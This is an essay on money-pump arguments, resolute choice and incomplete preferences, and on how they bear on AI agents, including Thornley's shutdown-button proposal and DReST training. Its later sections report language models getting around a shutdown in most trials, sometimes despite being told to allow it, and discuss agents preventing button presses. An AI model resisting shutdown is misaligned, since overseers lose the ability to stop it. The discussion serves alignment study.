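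But binding often costs something. Suppose the hyperbolic discounter has the voucher, redeemable for 100 on day 11, and knows that someone will offer it 60 in cash for the voucher on day 10. On day 0, it predicts that it will accept and considers that a bad deal. If a locksmith offers on day 0 to lock the voucher away until day 11 for a fee of 2, the agent pays. Even with foresight, it pays to keep a voucher it already had and could have kept for free by turning down the cash.

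The philosopher Edward McClennen used this kind of case to argue for resolute choice. *The feasibility of resolute choice* (2012), the online version of a chapter from his 1990 book, describes an entrepreneur who charges a foresighted agent a modest fee for a service it could have performed for itself. A resolute agent would turn down the cash on day 10, as planned.

### Resolute choice

A resolute agent carries out the plan it judged best at the start, even where it would choose differently if it faced the same options without a plan. McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier argue that this can be rational. In their view, a rational agent follows the method of deliberation that best serves its concerns, which may not be the method that always selects the best available action.

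Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle illustrates the disagreement. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. By the afternoon you will already have the money, so you will have nothing to gain from drinking. But if you know this, you may not be able to form the intention at midnight. Gauthier and McClennen think you should form the intention, collect the money and drink the toxin, though many people find it absurd to drink it at that point.

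The philosopher Fumagalli points out that people who deny that such intentions can be rational commonly assume that agents must maximise what they can get from the present onwards. Gauthier and McClennen reject that assumption, so repeating it doesn't answer them.

Michael Bratman defends a more moderate view, that agents should generally stick to a plan unless something is wrong with it, and should avoid changes they will later regret. The worker who spends her savings will regret it when she retires, so she has a reason to follow her plan. But she may not need to be resolute. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman discuss someone who takes a break from writing an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing never prevents the writer from finishing the memo, but too many extra seconds will. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that the writer needs to stop in time, whether or not the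 writer had planned when to stop.

### Separability

Resolute choice conflicts with *separability*, the principle that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach. Gustafsson relies on this principle when he uses backward induction. At the last offer in the Upfront Money Pump, for instance, he assumes that the agent will choose C, regardless of what it planned earlier, because it prefers C to A.

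The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that agents should judge decisions only by their consequences. On this view, an option the agent has passed by should not affect its choice, because that option is no longer a possible consequence of anything it does. It also should not matter whether the agent settles on a whole plan at the start or chooses one step at a time, if the same consequences are available either way. McClennen reconstructed the argument and showed that, with some technical assumptions, an agent that satisfies both requirements must maximise expected utility.

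*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) questions whether anyone has a reason to accept both. (The title uses "separability" in a different sense, for the idea behind the Independence axiom.) In the paper's example, an agent called Frieda enters a lottery with 100 tickets. If one of tickets 1 to 89 comes up, she gets nothing. Otherwise she can choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million unless ticket 100 comes up. Before the draw, she prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, so she plans to gamble. But if she gets the choice, she prefers the certain million. She has learned only that one of tickets 90 to 100 came up, which her plan already covered, so she is dynamically inconsistent even though she doesn't discount the future.

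If Frieda's aims at any moment depend on the prospects still open to her, she is right to take the million, even though she planned to gamble. If they depend on the prospects she had at the start, she is right to gamble, despite her preference for the certain million. The paper argues that each of Hammond's requirements makes sense on only one of these views, so neither view gives her a reason to satisfy both.

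The paper also considers a third view, on which only attitudes to outcomes count and gambles matter only as a means to outcomes. Without this view, one can't even show that an agent should avoid an option that turns out worse whatever happens, since the agent might value certainty enough to choose a guaranteed bad result. But on this view, the paper argues, Frieda can avoid the behaviour that costs her money without giving up her preferences.

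The hyperbolic discounter has a weaker case for sticking to its plan than Frieda does. After the draw, Frieda still prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, so she can justify sticking to her plan by a preference she still has. On day 10, the discounter no longer prefers 100 on day 11 to 60 on day 10, so its only reason to wait comes from a preference it used to have.

The economist Mark Machina rejects separability because he thinks risks an agent has already run can still matter to it. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to one of them outright. Abigail wins the toss. If only the remaining options mattered, the mother would face the same choice as before and should toss the coin again. Instead, she gives Abigail the treat.

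Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat fairly" and "Abigail gets the treat unfairly" are different outcomes. Once we describe the outcomes properly, she is choosing based on what she can still bring about. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson argue that the debate about dynamic inconsistency applies to preferences for fairness as well as to attitudes to risk. Gustafsson's reply works well for the mother, but it doesn't obviously work for Frieda if she cares only about the money in an outcome.

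### The case against resoluteness

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice stops looking plausible once someone explains how it works. He finds six versions in the literature and rejects all of them as answers to money-pump arguments.

The simplest way to stick to a plan is to follow it while preferring not to. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because an agent's preferences should already take into account everything it cares about. By the time the agent wants to deviate, the alternative to following the plan is something it prefers. A defender could reply that never having adopted the plan would have been worse than following it, but that is no longer an option.

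This objection depends on what a preference is. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank options mentally, and an agent can clearly act against a mental ranking. If a preference is a disposition to choose, it's less clear what acting against one would mean. Suppose an agent takes C over A whenever it faces the choice without an earlier plan, but keeps A when it has planned to. Its dispositions depend on its history, and calling that irrational requires assuming separability, which the resolute agent rejects.

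In another version, the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan, so it no longer wants to deviate. Gustafsson replies that if an agent has to give up its preferences to avoid exploitation, this confirms that something was wrong with them. He isn't troubled by evidence that people don't let themselves be money-pumped continuously, since they may have learned to revise their preferences. He adds that adopting new preferences is an extra option, which the original money pump didn't include. If we include it, we can also attach a large enough penalty that the agent won't choose it. For predicting behaviour, however, it matters how much the agent revises, since it might change its preferences only for the duration of one plan and then return to the same cyclic preferences.

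An agent might instead lose the ability to deviate once it adopts a plan. Gustafsson finds this implausible, partly because making a plan doesn't feel like losing an ability. That feeling is weak evidence about software. A program that calculates a plan once and carries it out without rechecking its preferences can't deviate. But Gustafsson's point about extra options also applies here, since the original money pump doesn't include an option to lock in a plan.

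Two further versions add a preference for being steadfast. The first treats it as a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to act on. Gustafsson says that it should simply be part of the agent's overall preferences. The second describes the outcomes in more detail, so that "A, as planned" differs from "A". Gustafsson replies that having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it, because the reasons for making it may no longer apply and it would be irrational to care about the plan for its own sake.

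The last version is weaker and requires the agent to follow its plan only as long as it doesn't prefer to deviate. This doesn't help against the Upfront Money Pump, where the agent prefers to deviate, but it can protect an agent with preferential gaps. Gustafsson objects that if the agent has no preference for following the plan, it's hard to see why deviating would be irrational.

Even if Gustafsson is right that resoluteness is irrational, a resolute agent with cyclic preferences keeps its money in the Upfront Money Pump. So someone who expects capable AI agents to lose their cyclic preferences needs a reason to think they won't become resolute instead.

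### Trained policies as plan-followers

Some ways of training AI agents seem to favour resolute choice. Developers can train an agent on its *return*, the total reward from a whole attempt at a task. If the attempt scores highly, the algorithm reinforces even actions that look bad in isolation. *Value learning* seems closer to foresight, because it trains the agent to estimate the reward still to come at each point, working back from later steps to earlier ones. These comparisons are inferences from how the methods work, and both have limits.

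In Lattimore and Hutter's three-step example, if developers score whole attempts using the first step's weights, waiting for the later 3 gets the highest score, 9. Training will therefore favour waiting, even though the second step's weights favour the immediate 3. If developers instead train each choice using the weights of its own step, the agent learns to take the immediate 3 at the second step. Its estimate of what it will get by continuing then falls to 5, so it learns to take the 4 at the first step.

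But the two methods differ in this way only if the weights are time-inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if the weights are time-consistent, an agent does equally well whether it follows the plan that was best at the start, chooses the best plan afresh at every step, or uses backward induction. Exponential discounting, the most common choice, is time-consistent. So in most cases both kinds of training should aim for equally good policies, and we can't tell from an agent's success whether it is resolute.

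Value learning resembles foresight only if the value estimates reflect what the agent will actually do later. If they instead assume that the agent will later choose whatever looks best by its current weights, the agent is naive and repeatedly mispredicts its own choices.

Training on the whole return doesn't necessarily produce a resolute agent either. The agent may have no plan, only a tendency to act in a certain way in each situation, which the algorithm has strengthened because it led to high scores. To find out whether the agent is resolute, researchers would have to compare its choice when it reaches the second step from the first with its choice when it starts at the second step with the same options. If it waits in the first case and takes the immediate 3 in the second, it is behaving like a resolute agent.

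An agent that receives only a description of its remaining options can't behave like this, because it can't tell the two cases apart. An agent built on a language model usually can, because it reads a record of its earlier steps, which may include a plan it wrote. Its choices can therefore depend on options it passed up earlier. Training could teach it to treat the cases differently if developers scored attempts that started at the first step with the first step's weights, and attempts that started at the second step with the second step's weights. Such an agent would stick to its plans without having to overrule any inner ranking.

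A consistent training score doesn't guarantee consistent preferences. Language models learn from text by people whose preferences often reverse as a reward gets closer, and a model might imitate this when it chooses between dated rewards, even if its later training involves no hyperbolic discounting. Researchers can test this conjecture by offering a model the same two rewards when both are far off and again when the earlier one is close.

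### One agent or several

Developers often retrain a model, and the new version may prefer not to carry out the old version's plans. Whether this is dynamic inconsistency depends partly on whether the two versions are the same agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets aside people who have changed so much that they have no lasting concerns, for whom inconsistent choices over time may be inevitable. Two versions of a model that share little more than a name might be like these people. The case for treating them as one agent is stronger if both work on the same long-term project and the new version inherits the old one's notes.

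Even then, retraining is more like a change of taste than like hyperbolic discounting, because the rule that produces the preferences has changed. If the old version's plan made no allowance for retraining, it didn't cover the new version's situation. If the old version expected retraining and planned what its successor should do, but the successor prefers something else, the case fits the definition of dynamic inconsistency as long as the two versions are one agent.

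A model whose preferences differ between contexts is usually not dynamically inconsistent. It might prefer A in one conversation and B in another running at the same time. Neither conversation comes first, and neither contains a plan for the other, so the model is more like the person who swims on Wednesday but not on Tuesday. But a model might also make a plan in one conversation and leave instructions for carrying it out in the next. If it then read them, learned nothing unexpected and preferred to ignore them, it would be departing from its plan much as the whisky drinker did.

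Someone who relies on the model can lose money whether we count its versions as one agent or two. Suppose a company has the voucher for 60 on day 10 and lets a model trade on its behalf. The model discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9, so on day 0 it pays 2 to exchange the voucher for the one worth 100 on day 11. The company then switches to a new version with γ = 0.5, which pays 9 on day 10 to reverse the exchange. The company has lost 11, even though each version is consistent.

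## Incomplete preferences

Both versions of the company's trading model can rank any two vouchers. Other agents may have pairs of options that they don't rank at all, which violates Completeness. The money pump for these agents is unusual because their preferences don't force them to pay.

### Gaps and exact ties

Suppose a graduate has two job offers, one as a nurse and one as a carpenter, each at £35,000 a year, and she prefers neither. Making one offer slightly worse ("souring" it) can show whether she has a preferential gap or is exactly indifferent, just as making one slightly better can. If the carpentry firm cuts its offer to £34,500 and she still has no preference, she has a gap. If she now prefers nursing, either she was indifferent or her gap is narrower than £500, and a smaller cut would be needed to tell which. Even if she has a gap, she would probably prefer nursing if the carpentry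 firm offered only £5,000.

A graduate is choosing between carpentry at £35,000 (A), carpentry at £34,500 (A−), and nursing (B). If she has a gap in her preferences, she prefers A to A− but has no preference between either of them and B. This lack of preference can't be indifference if her preferences are transitive. If she were indifferent between A and B, and between B and A−, she would also be indifferent between A and A−, but she prefers A because it pays £500 more.

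Bales, Cohen and Handfield say in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that incomplete preferences are everywhere in ordinary life. They object that orthodox decision theory classes people with these preferences as irrational and therefore gives them no advice.

An agent's preferences can have gaps because it judges options by more than one standard. The graduate might score jobs for security and again for enjoyment, and prefer one job to another only if it does better on both. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes a similar approach as the dominant way to represent incomplete preferences. In that approach, the agent has a set of utility functions instead of one, and it prefers X to Y when X has the higher expected utility on every function in the set.

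### A pump that needs the agent's cooperation

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the basic pump against incomplete preferences in 1997. The agent starts with A. The exploiter offers to swap it for B and, if the agent accepts, offers to swap B for A−. The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept the first swap. It doesn't prefer B to A− either, so it may accept the second. If it accepts both, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A, even though it knew about both offers from the start.

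But the agent could refuse either offer without going against any of its preferences. If it tossed a fair coin each time, it would end up worse off only one time in four. In the Upfront Money Pump, by contrast, a forward-looking agent with cyclic preferences can avoid paying only by choosing something it expects to be worse.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls a pump *forcing* if the agent's preferences compel it to take the loss and *non-forcing* if they merely allow it. A non-forcing pump might be enough for the normative claim, since one could argue that there is something wrong with preferences that allow an agent to knowingly take a loss. It isn't enough for the predictive claim, which also depends on what the agent does when its preferences don't settle the matter. Chang's pump shows only that the agent might take the loss.

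### Why the other pumps get weaker

Completeness also supports the arguments for the other axioms. The Upfront Money Pump doesn't need it, because each step relies on a strict preference, so the argument against cyclic preferences holds without it. But Transitivity requires more than the absence of cycles. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. Its preferences violate Transitivity without forming a cycle. An exploiter could offer to swap the agent's A for C, planning to charge it to move up to B and again to move up to A, but the agent can refuse the first swap.

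Completeness rules out this escape. If the agent has to rank A against C, it can violate Transitivity only by preferring C to A, which makes a cycle, or by being exactly indifferent between them. An exploiter can break an exact tie by adding a small sweetener to C, such as a penny that the agent cares about, so that the agent prefers the sweetened C to A. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between A and C, the same penny may not make it prefer C.

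The money-pump argument for Independence has the same problem. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but has no preference between a coin toss for A or C and a coin toss for B or C. If the agent is indifferent between the tosses, an exploiter can improve the second one slightly and the agent will prefer it. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between the tosses, it may still have no preference after the improvement, so the exploiter again depends on the agent choosing an option it doesn't prefer.

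### Thornley's rule

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that agents with gaps in their preferences can protect themselves by never choosing an option they consider worse than one they have already turned down. In Chang's pump, an agent that has swapped A for B has turned down A. Since A− is worse than A, the agent then refuses to swap B for A−. It could also have kept A at the start.

Thornley claims that this rule blocks every money pump for Completeness and never makes the agent act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows all the offers in advance, and that it uses backward induction.

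To see why, suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. That conflicts with the agent's preferences only if Z is worse than Y. In that case Z is also worse than X, by transitivity, so both remaining options are worse than X. An agent that looked ahead would have taken X, so it never faces this conflict.

The argument fails if the agent doesn't foresee its later options. It might give up X for something that turns out to lead only to Y and Z, and the rule would then forbid both. However, an agent with complete preferences can make the same mistake if it doesn't know what is coming, so the problem isn't specific to incomplete preferences.

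Thornley concludes that if an agent can keep the gaps in its preferences, follow those preferences and avoid every such loss, the threat of exploitation gives us little reason to expect capable agents to have complete preferences. It therefore also gives us little reason to expect them to maximise expected utility.

### Petersen's theorems

Petersen proves a more general version of this result. He calls an agent *unexploitable* if no forcing pump works on it, and *invulnerable* if no non-forcing pump works on it either. An invulnerable agent also never passes up a sure gain.

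His agents' preferences must satisfy *Suzumura consistency* but need not be transitive. Suzumura consistency rules out any cycle of options in which each is at least as preferred as the next and at least one is strictly preferred to the next. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C satisfies this condition but not Transitivity. For complete preferences, the two conditions are equivalent.

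Petersen's agents follow a rule that builds on Strong Maximality, from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Strong Maximality, an agent making a single choice discards every option that is worse than another, and then every option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. It may choose anything that remains. Petersen's version for sequences of choices, Dynamic Strong Maximality, adds that the agent must not follow a plan that was worse than another plan open to it earlier. In Chang's pump, this version permits the agent to end up with A or B but not A−.

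Petersen shows that when there is no uncertainty, even an agent that ignores the future is safe from forcing money pumps, as long as it is Suzumura consistent and follows Bradley's rule. To protect the agent from non-forcing pumps as well, he has it look ahead and follow a rule he proposes. If it knows exactly what each choice leads to, it reaches only outcomes that were acceptable at the start.

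Under uncertainty, Petersen assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same and that it evaluates a plan by weighting the plan's outcome in each contingency by the probability of that contingency. An agent that repeatedly picks an acceptable plan without predicting its own later choices also needs the probability of each event not to depend on what it plans to do afterwards, but an agent that uses backward induction doesn't. Backward induction with Bradley's original rule isn't enough, because it compares only the options at each point and can miss a better one elsewhere.

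These theorems give sufficient conditions for avoiding losses, so gaps don't in themselves lead to losses, however long or complicated the sequence of choices. But a trained agent with gaps may not follow Petersen's rule, or anything like it.

### Can the past matter?

Gustafsson's money-pump argument for Completeness relies on separability, the principle that an agent's past is irrelevant to what it may rationally choose. If two agents each hold B and can swap it for A−, they have the same options, even if one gave up A to get B and the other has had B all along. The agent that has always had B may rationally accept the swap, so by separability the other may too. Each step from A to B to A− would then be rationally permissible, even though the agent could foresee the loss. Gustafsson attributes this problem to the gap in the agent's preferences.

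Under Thornley's rule, the first agent has to refuse the swap and the second doesn't, so an agent's choice depends on its past. Gustafsson objects that the weakest form of resolute choice gives the agent no reason to stick to its plan, and this objection applies to Thornley's rule too.

A defender of gaps can reply that this departs from separability much less than full resolute choice does. A resolute agent with cyclic preferences has to turn down something it prefers, whereas an agent with a gap is choosing between options it doesn't rank. The agent with a gap needs some other basis for choosing, and avoiding a loss seems better than tossing a coin. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley uses a puzzle about choosing between a scuba holiday and a safari to argue that agents with incomplete preferences can still choose rationally over time. His solution suggests that the link between what an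 agent prefers and what it may rationally choose is more subtle than philosophers usually assume.

An agent that follows Thornley's rule avoids A−, whether or not the agent is rational. But the rule makes the agent's preferences harder to observe, because after giving up A, it always picks B over A−, just as it would if it preferred B. To find the preferential gap between B and A−, a researcher would have to offer the agent that choice without first offering A.

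### The subagents debate

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has defended both sides of this question. His essay *Why Subagents?* describes an agent that prefers anchovy pizza to mushroom when it has anchovy, and mushroom to anchovy when it has mushroom, so it never trades one for the other. Wentworth argued that this agent is not necessarily exploitable, although no utility function over toppings describes its preferences. One can think of it as a committee of *subagents*, each with its own utility function, that trades only if no member objects.

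Four years later, he and David Lorell retracted this in *Why Not Subagents?*, which argues that incomplete preferences do lead to losses. The argument relies on deals the subagents could make with each other in advance.

Suppose an agent has two subagents and holds a cheese pizza worth 1 to each of them. Someone will toss a coin. On heads, the agent can swap the cheese pizza for one with anchovies, worth 3 to the first subagent and nothing to the second. On tails, it can swap it for one with mushrooms, worth nothing to the first and 3 to the second. One subagent objects to each swap, so the agent refuses both. But its possible plans have these expected utilities:

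| Plan | First subagent | Second subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Never swap | 1 | 1 |
| Swap only on heads | 2 | 0.5 |
| Swap only on tails | 0.5 | 2 |
| Always swap | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both subagents expect to do better if the agent always swaps than if it never does, so before the toss they would agree to a contract that commits it to swapping. An agent that keeps to this contract acts as if it had complete preferences and were maximising the sum of the two utilities. Wentworth and Lorell conclude in *Why Not Subagents?* that a system which avoids dominated choices will, with probability 1, end up without the kind of preference gap that causes these losses, because otherwise it could improve its contract.

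Petersen's rule also excludes never swapping, because both utility functions rank that plan below always swapping. It permits the other three plans without ranking them, so the agent still has a gap, but now it is between plans. However, some agent with complete preferences would also choose each of these plans. Swapping only on heads maximises the first subagent's utility, swapping only on tails maximises the second's, and always swapping maximises the sum of the two.

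In a discussion of Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that the agent therefore completes its preferences as soon as it picks a plan, and acts like an ordinary maximiser from then on. Petersen replied that we can't infer a preference from a single choice. If the agent is offered A, B and A+ (a slightly better version of A) and picks B, it might pick A+ the next time it gets the same offer. A prediction based on a supposed preference for B would then be wrong.

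Wentworth asks whether preferential gaps remain in what the agent does, while Petersen asks whether they remain in what it is permitted to do. If the agent picks a single plan for its whole life, an observer may never see the difference.

Petersen also considers whether an agent's gaps could close as it makes more choices, a worry he calls *trammelling*. He and Eric Chen compare the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still picked its direction arbitrarily. Petersen acknowledges that this argument is conceptual, and it applies only if the agent already knew which choices might come up.

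The harder case is an agent that discovers options it had never considered. Suppose it gives up A for B, expecting no further choices, and then unexpectedly gets the chance to swap B for A−. An extended version of Petersen's rule makes it keep B, so it behaves as if it preferred B to A−. Petersen proves that this effect, called trammelling, has a limit, at least when chance events play no part in the sequence. If the options fall into separate classes, and the agent can compare options only within a class, at least one option per class remains unaffected. The agent's choice among these options always remains arbitrary. If the agent discovers only new routes to outcomes it already knew about, no trammelling occurs.

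One can also resist the subagents' contract itself. Always swapping leads to an anchovy or mushroom pizza, and the agent as a whole prefers neither to the cheese pizza. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proposes *Negative Dominance*, the principle that an agent should prefer one prospect to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. An agent that follows this principle doesn't prefer always swapping to never swapping, so it has no reason to sign the contract.

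However, the paper proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence for agents whose preferences are incomplete over a sufficiently rich set of options, so such an agent has to give up one of them. If it keeps Independence by evaluating prospects with a set of utility functions, as Petersen's agents do, the contract looks like a clear improvement. If it keeps Negative Dominance, it can turn down the contract, but anyone defending its preferences has to answer the arguments for Independence.

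### Why designers might want gaps

Some researchers want to create gaps in an agent's preferences deliberately. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) agree with Thornley and Petersen that rational agents needn't maximise expected utility. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they propose designing tool-like AI systems whose preferences are locally coherent but don't fit any single utility function.

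Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to build an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. One of his theorems, set out in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), shows why such an agent is hard to build.

The agent can leave the button alone, act to make a press less likely, or press it itself. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it uses backward induction, that it likes a higher chance of something it prefers, and that it cares about the results of interfering with the button but not about the interference itself. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects to happen with one, it will reliably prevent a press, because doing so gives it a higher chance of the result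 it prefers. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably press the button.

An agent that is indifferent between the two results has no such motive, but it can't be indifferent in every case and still be useful. A *trajectory* is the complete course of events from the moment the agent starts until it shuts down. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one in which it earns ten coins, and also between the same short trajectory and a long one in which it earns eleven. By transitivity, it is indifferent between ten coins and eleven, so it has no reason to earn the extra coin. If the agent has a gap instead, it can prefer eleven coins to ten in trajectories of the same length and still have no preference between either of those trajectories and the short one.

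Thornley calls this pattern *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. POST alone isn't enough, because an agent can lack a preference between two outcomes and still care about their probabilities. The agent with two subagents, for instance, preferred a gamble between anchovy and mushroom to a certain cheese pizza, though it preferred neither topping to cheese. Thornley therefore adds a principle for choices under uncertainty. In Petersen's rough summary, it requires the agent not to mind shifting probability between trajectories that end at different times.

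Another participant in the discussion of Petersen's article argued that an agent with gaps might still interfere with its button. Suppose it can have A now, or take B and later trade it for A+, which is better than A. If it looks ahead, it will give up A for B, even though it doesn't prefer B to A. Similarly, an agent might arrange to be off for a while so that it can restart in better circumstances. Petersen replied that his rule lets the agent end up with either B or A+, so it has no reason to make one more likely than the other. But the agent does have a reason to avoid A, so a gap between two states, such as being on and being off, won't stop it from moving between them to reach something better. It therefore matters that Thornley's gaps are between complete trajectories.

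### Training agents to have gaps

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) tried to use reinforcement learning to train agents to satisfy POST. Their agents move around *gridworlds*, small grids with walls, coins and a button. An agent collects a coin by moving onto its square. It is shut down after a fixed number of steps, but it can delay this by moving onto the button.

The researchers used a reward called DReST, for *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*. It reduces the reward for coins when an agent keeps choosing games of the same length, so the agent does best by varying the length while collecting as many coins as it can each time. They then measured two things. If p(l) is the probability that the agent's game has length l, the first measure is

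Neutrality = −Σ p(l) · log₂ p(l), summed over the possible lengths.

With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, an agent that chooses one length 90% of the time scores about 0.47, and an agent that always chooses the same length scores 0.

The second measure compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could expect to collect in a game of that length:

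Usefulness = Σ p(l) · (expected coins at length l ÷ best possible expected coins at length l).

If an agent chooses each length half the time, and collects everything it can in short games but only half of what it can in long ones, its Usefulness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Thorstad reports that agents trained with DReST scored close to the maximum on both measures.

A high Neutrality score alone doesn't distinguish a preferential gap from indifference. The souring test does, and according to Thorstad, a fully Neutral agent passes it because it keeps randomising even as the coins available in the longer game increase. But Neutrality doesn't directly measure whether an agent would give up coins to change the length of its game, which matters more for shutdown. An agent can get a perfect Neutrality score by pressing the delay button in half its games.

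### The price of neutrality

Thorstad argues that this training makes agents worse at their tasks. In his example gridworld, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and only the longer game leaves time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect both, while a Neutral agent presses it only half the time. Both get perfect Usefulness scores because that measure never compares games of different lengths.

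He compares the Neutral agent to someone who reasons that they should not pay their taxes because they will be better off with the money whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the Neutral agent does as well as it can at each length but ignores that it can influence the length.

Thorstad points out that the loss can be as large as we like if the longer game contains enough coins. But the loss is limited as a share of what the agent could have collected. With two lengths, a perfectly Neutral and Useful agent picks each length half the time and collects as many coins as that length allows, so on average it gets at least half as many as an agent that always picks the better length. With ten lengths, this minimum falls to a tenth.

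Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of Usefulness differs from ordinary usefulness. A defender of the proposal could add that they want an agent that won't keep itself running longer to get more done. If the extra time is valuable, the people in charge can leave the agent running.

Whether the training is worth this drawback depends partly on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad thinks we can learn little about this from Thornley's theorem, because it leaves out what happens when a person asks the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down could also be evidence that carrying on would be harmful, which would change what the agent expects from staying on. And an agent that cares about human wishes would care about defying a request, whereas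 Thornley assumes that the agent is indifferent to the interference itself.

The experiments that Thorstad reviews give some support to both sides. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen language models to solve a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4, which resisted in 2% of trials when told that this instruction took priority over all others. In a separate test of three leading models, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance by explaining exactly how to comply.

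Thorstad concludes that developers should make shutdown requests clear and give reasons for them. That would take much less effort than training agents to ignore the length of their trajectories, but it works only if the agent is disposed to follow the request. Thornley's proposal is meant for agents that might not be, since an agent with the right gaps in its preferences would have no motive to resist shutdown even if it didn't care what people asked of it.

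## Choices under risk

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill also propose training AI agents to be averse to gambles over money and other resources, so that an agent with bad goals would rather accept a modest payment for cooperating than attempt a rebellion that might fail. Whether an exploiter could money-pump such an agent depends on what makes it risk-averse.

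Suppose three agents each choose between a sure $40 and a coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, and all three take the $40. The first agent's utility is the square root of the number of dollars. The second values every dollar equally but squares its chance of winning, so it treats a chance of ½ as ¼ and values the toss at $25. The third ignores the best quarter of the possible results and averages the rest. Tails makes up two-thirds of the remainder, so it values the toss at about $33.

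The first agent maximises expected utility, so it satisfies all four axioms and the usual money pumps don't work on it, however cautious it is. The other two give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities, which violates Independence, and an exploiter can get either of them to pay for something it could have kept for free. Someone who only saw them take the $40 couldn't tell the three apart.

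### The Allais choices

The best-known violation of Independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. Imagine a lottery with 100 tickets, one of which will come up. There are four ways it could pay:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Mixed gamble | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
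| 10% chance of $5 million | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer the sure million to the mixed gamble, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. They also prefer the 10% chance of $5 million to the 11% chance of $1 million, because they will probably get nothing either way and one prize is much larger.

But in each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option is taken. The options differ only on the first eleven tickets, where both choices are between $1 million for certain and $5 million unless ticket 1 comes up. According to Independence, what the other 89 tickets pay shouldn't matter.

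No utility function for money produces both preferences. If $0 has a utility of 0, preferring the sure million requires

u($1M) > 0.10 · u($5M) + 0.89 · u($1M), which simplifies to 0.11 · u($1M) > 0.10 · u($5M).

Preferring the 10% chance of $5 million requires exactly the opposite, 0.10 · u($5M) > 0.11 · u($1M).

The preferences may satisfy Independence after all if we describe the outcomes more finely. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million might be much more disappointing than getting nothing in a lottery one expected to lose. If so, the table lists two different outcomes as "$0". This explanation is plausible, at least for people.

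Caution about *unknown* probabilities can violate Independence too. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, a ball is drawn from an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 if the ball is red than if it is black. But they would also rather win $100 if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. In both cases they choose the bet whose odds they know. Within each pair of bets, yellow pays the same, so under Independence it should not affect which bet they prefer.

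### Risk-weighted utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends preferences like Allais's in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. In her theory, an agent has a utility function, a set of probabilities and also a *risk function* r, which determines how much weight it gives to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. To value a prospect, list its outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Let P₂ be the probability of getting at least the second-worst outcome, P₃ the probability of getting at least the third-worst, and so on. The prospect's risk-weighted utility is

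u₁ + r(P₂) · (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) · (u₃ − u₂) + …

The agent starts with the utility it is sure to get and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting that improvement. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², every uncertain improvement gets a weight smaller than its probability, so the agent is cautious.

Suppose r(p) = p², and $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2:

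| | Risk-weighted utility | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed gamble | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 | 0.20 |

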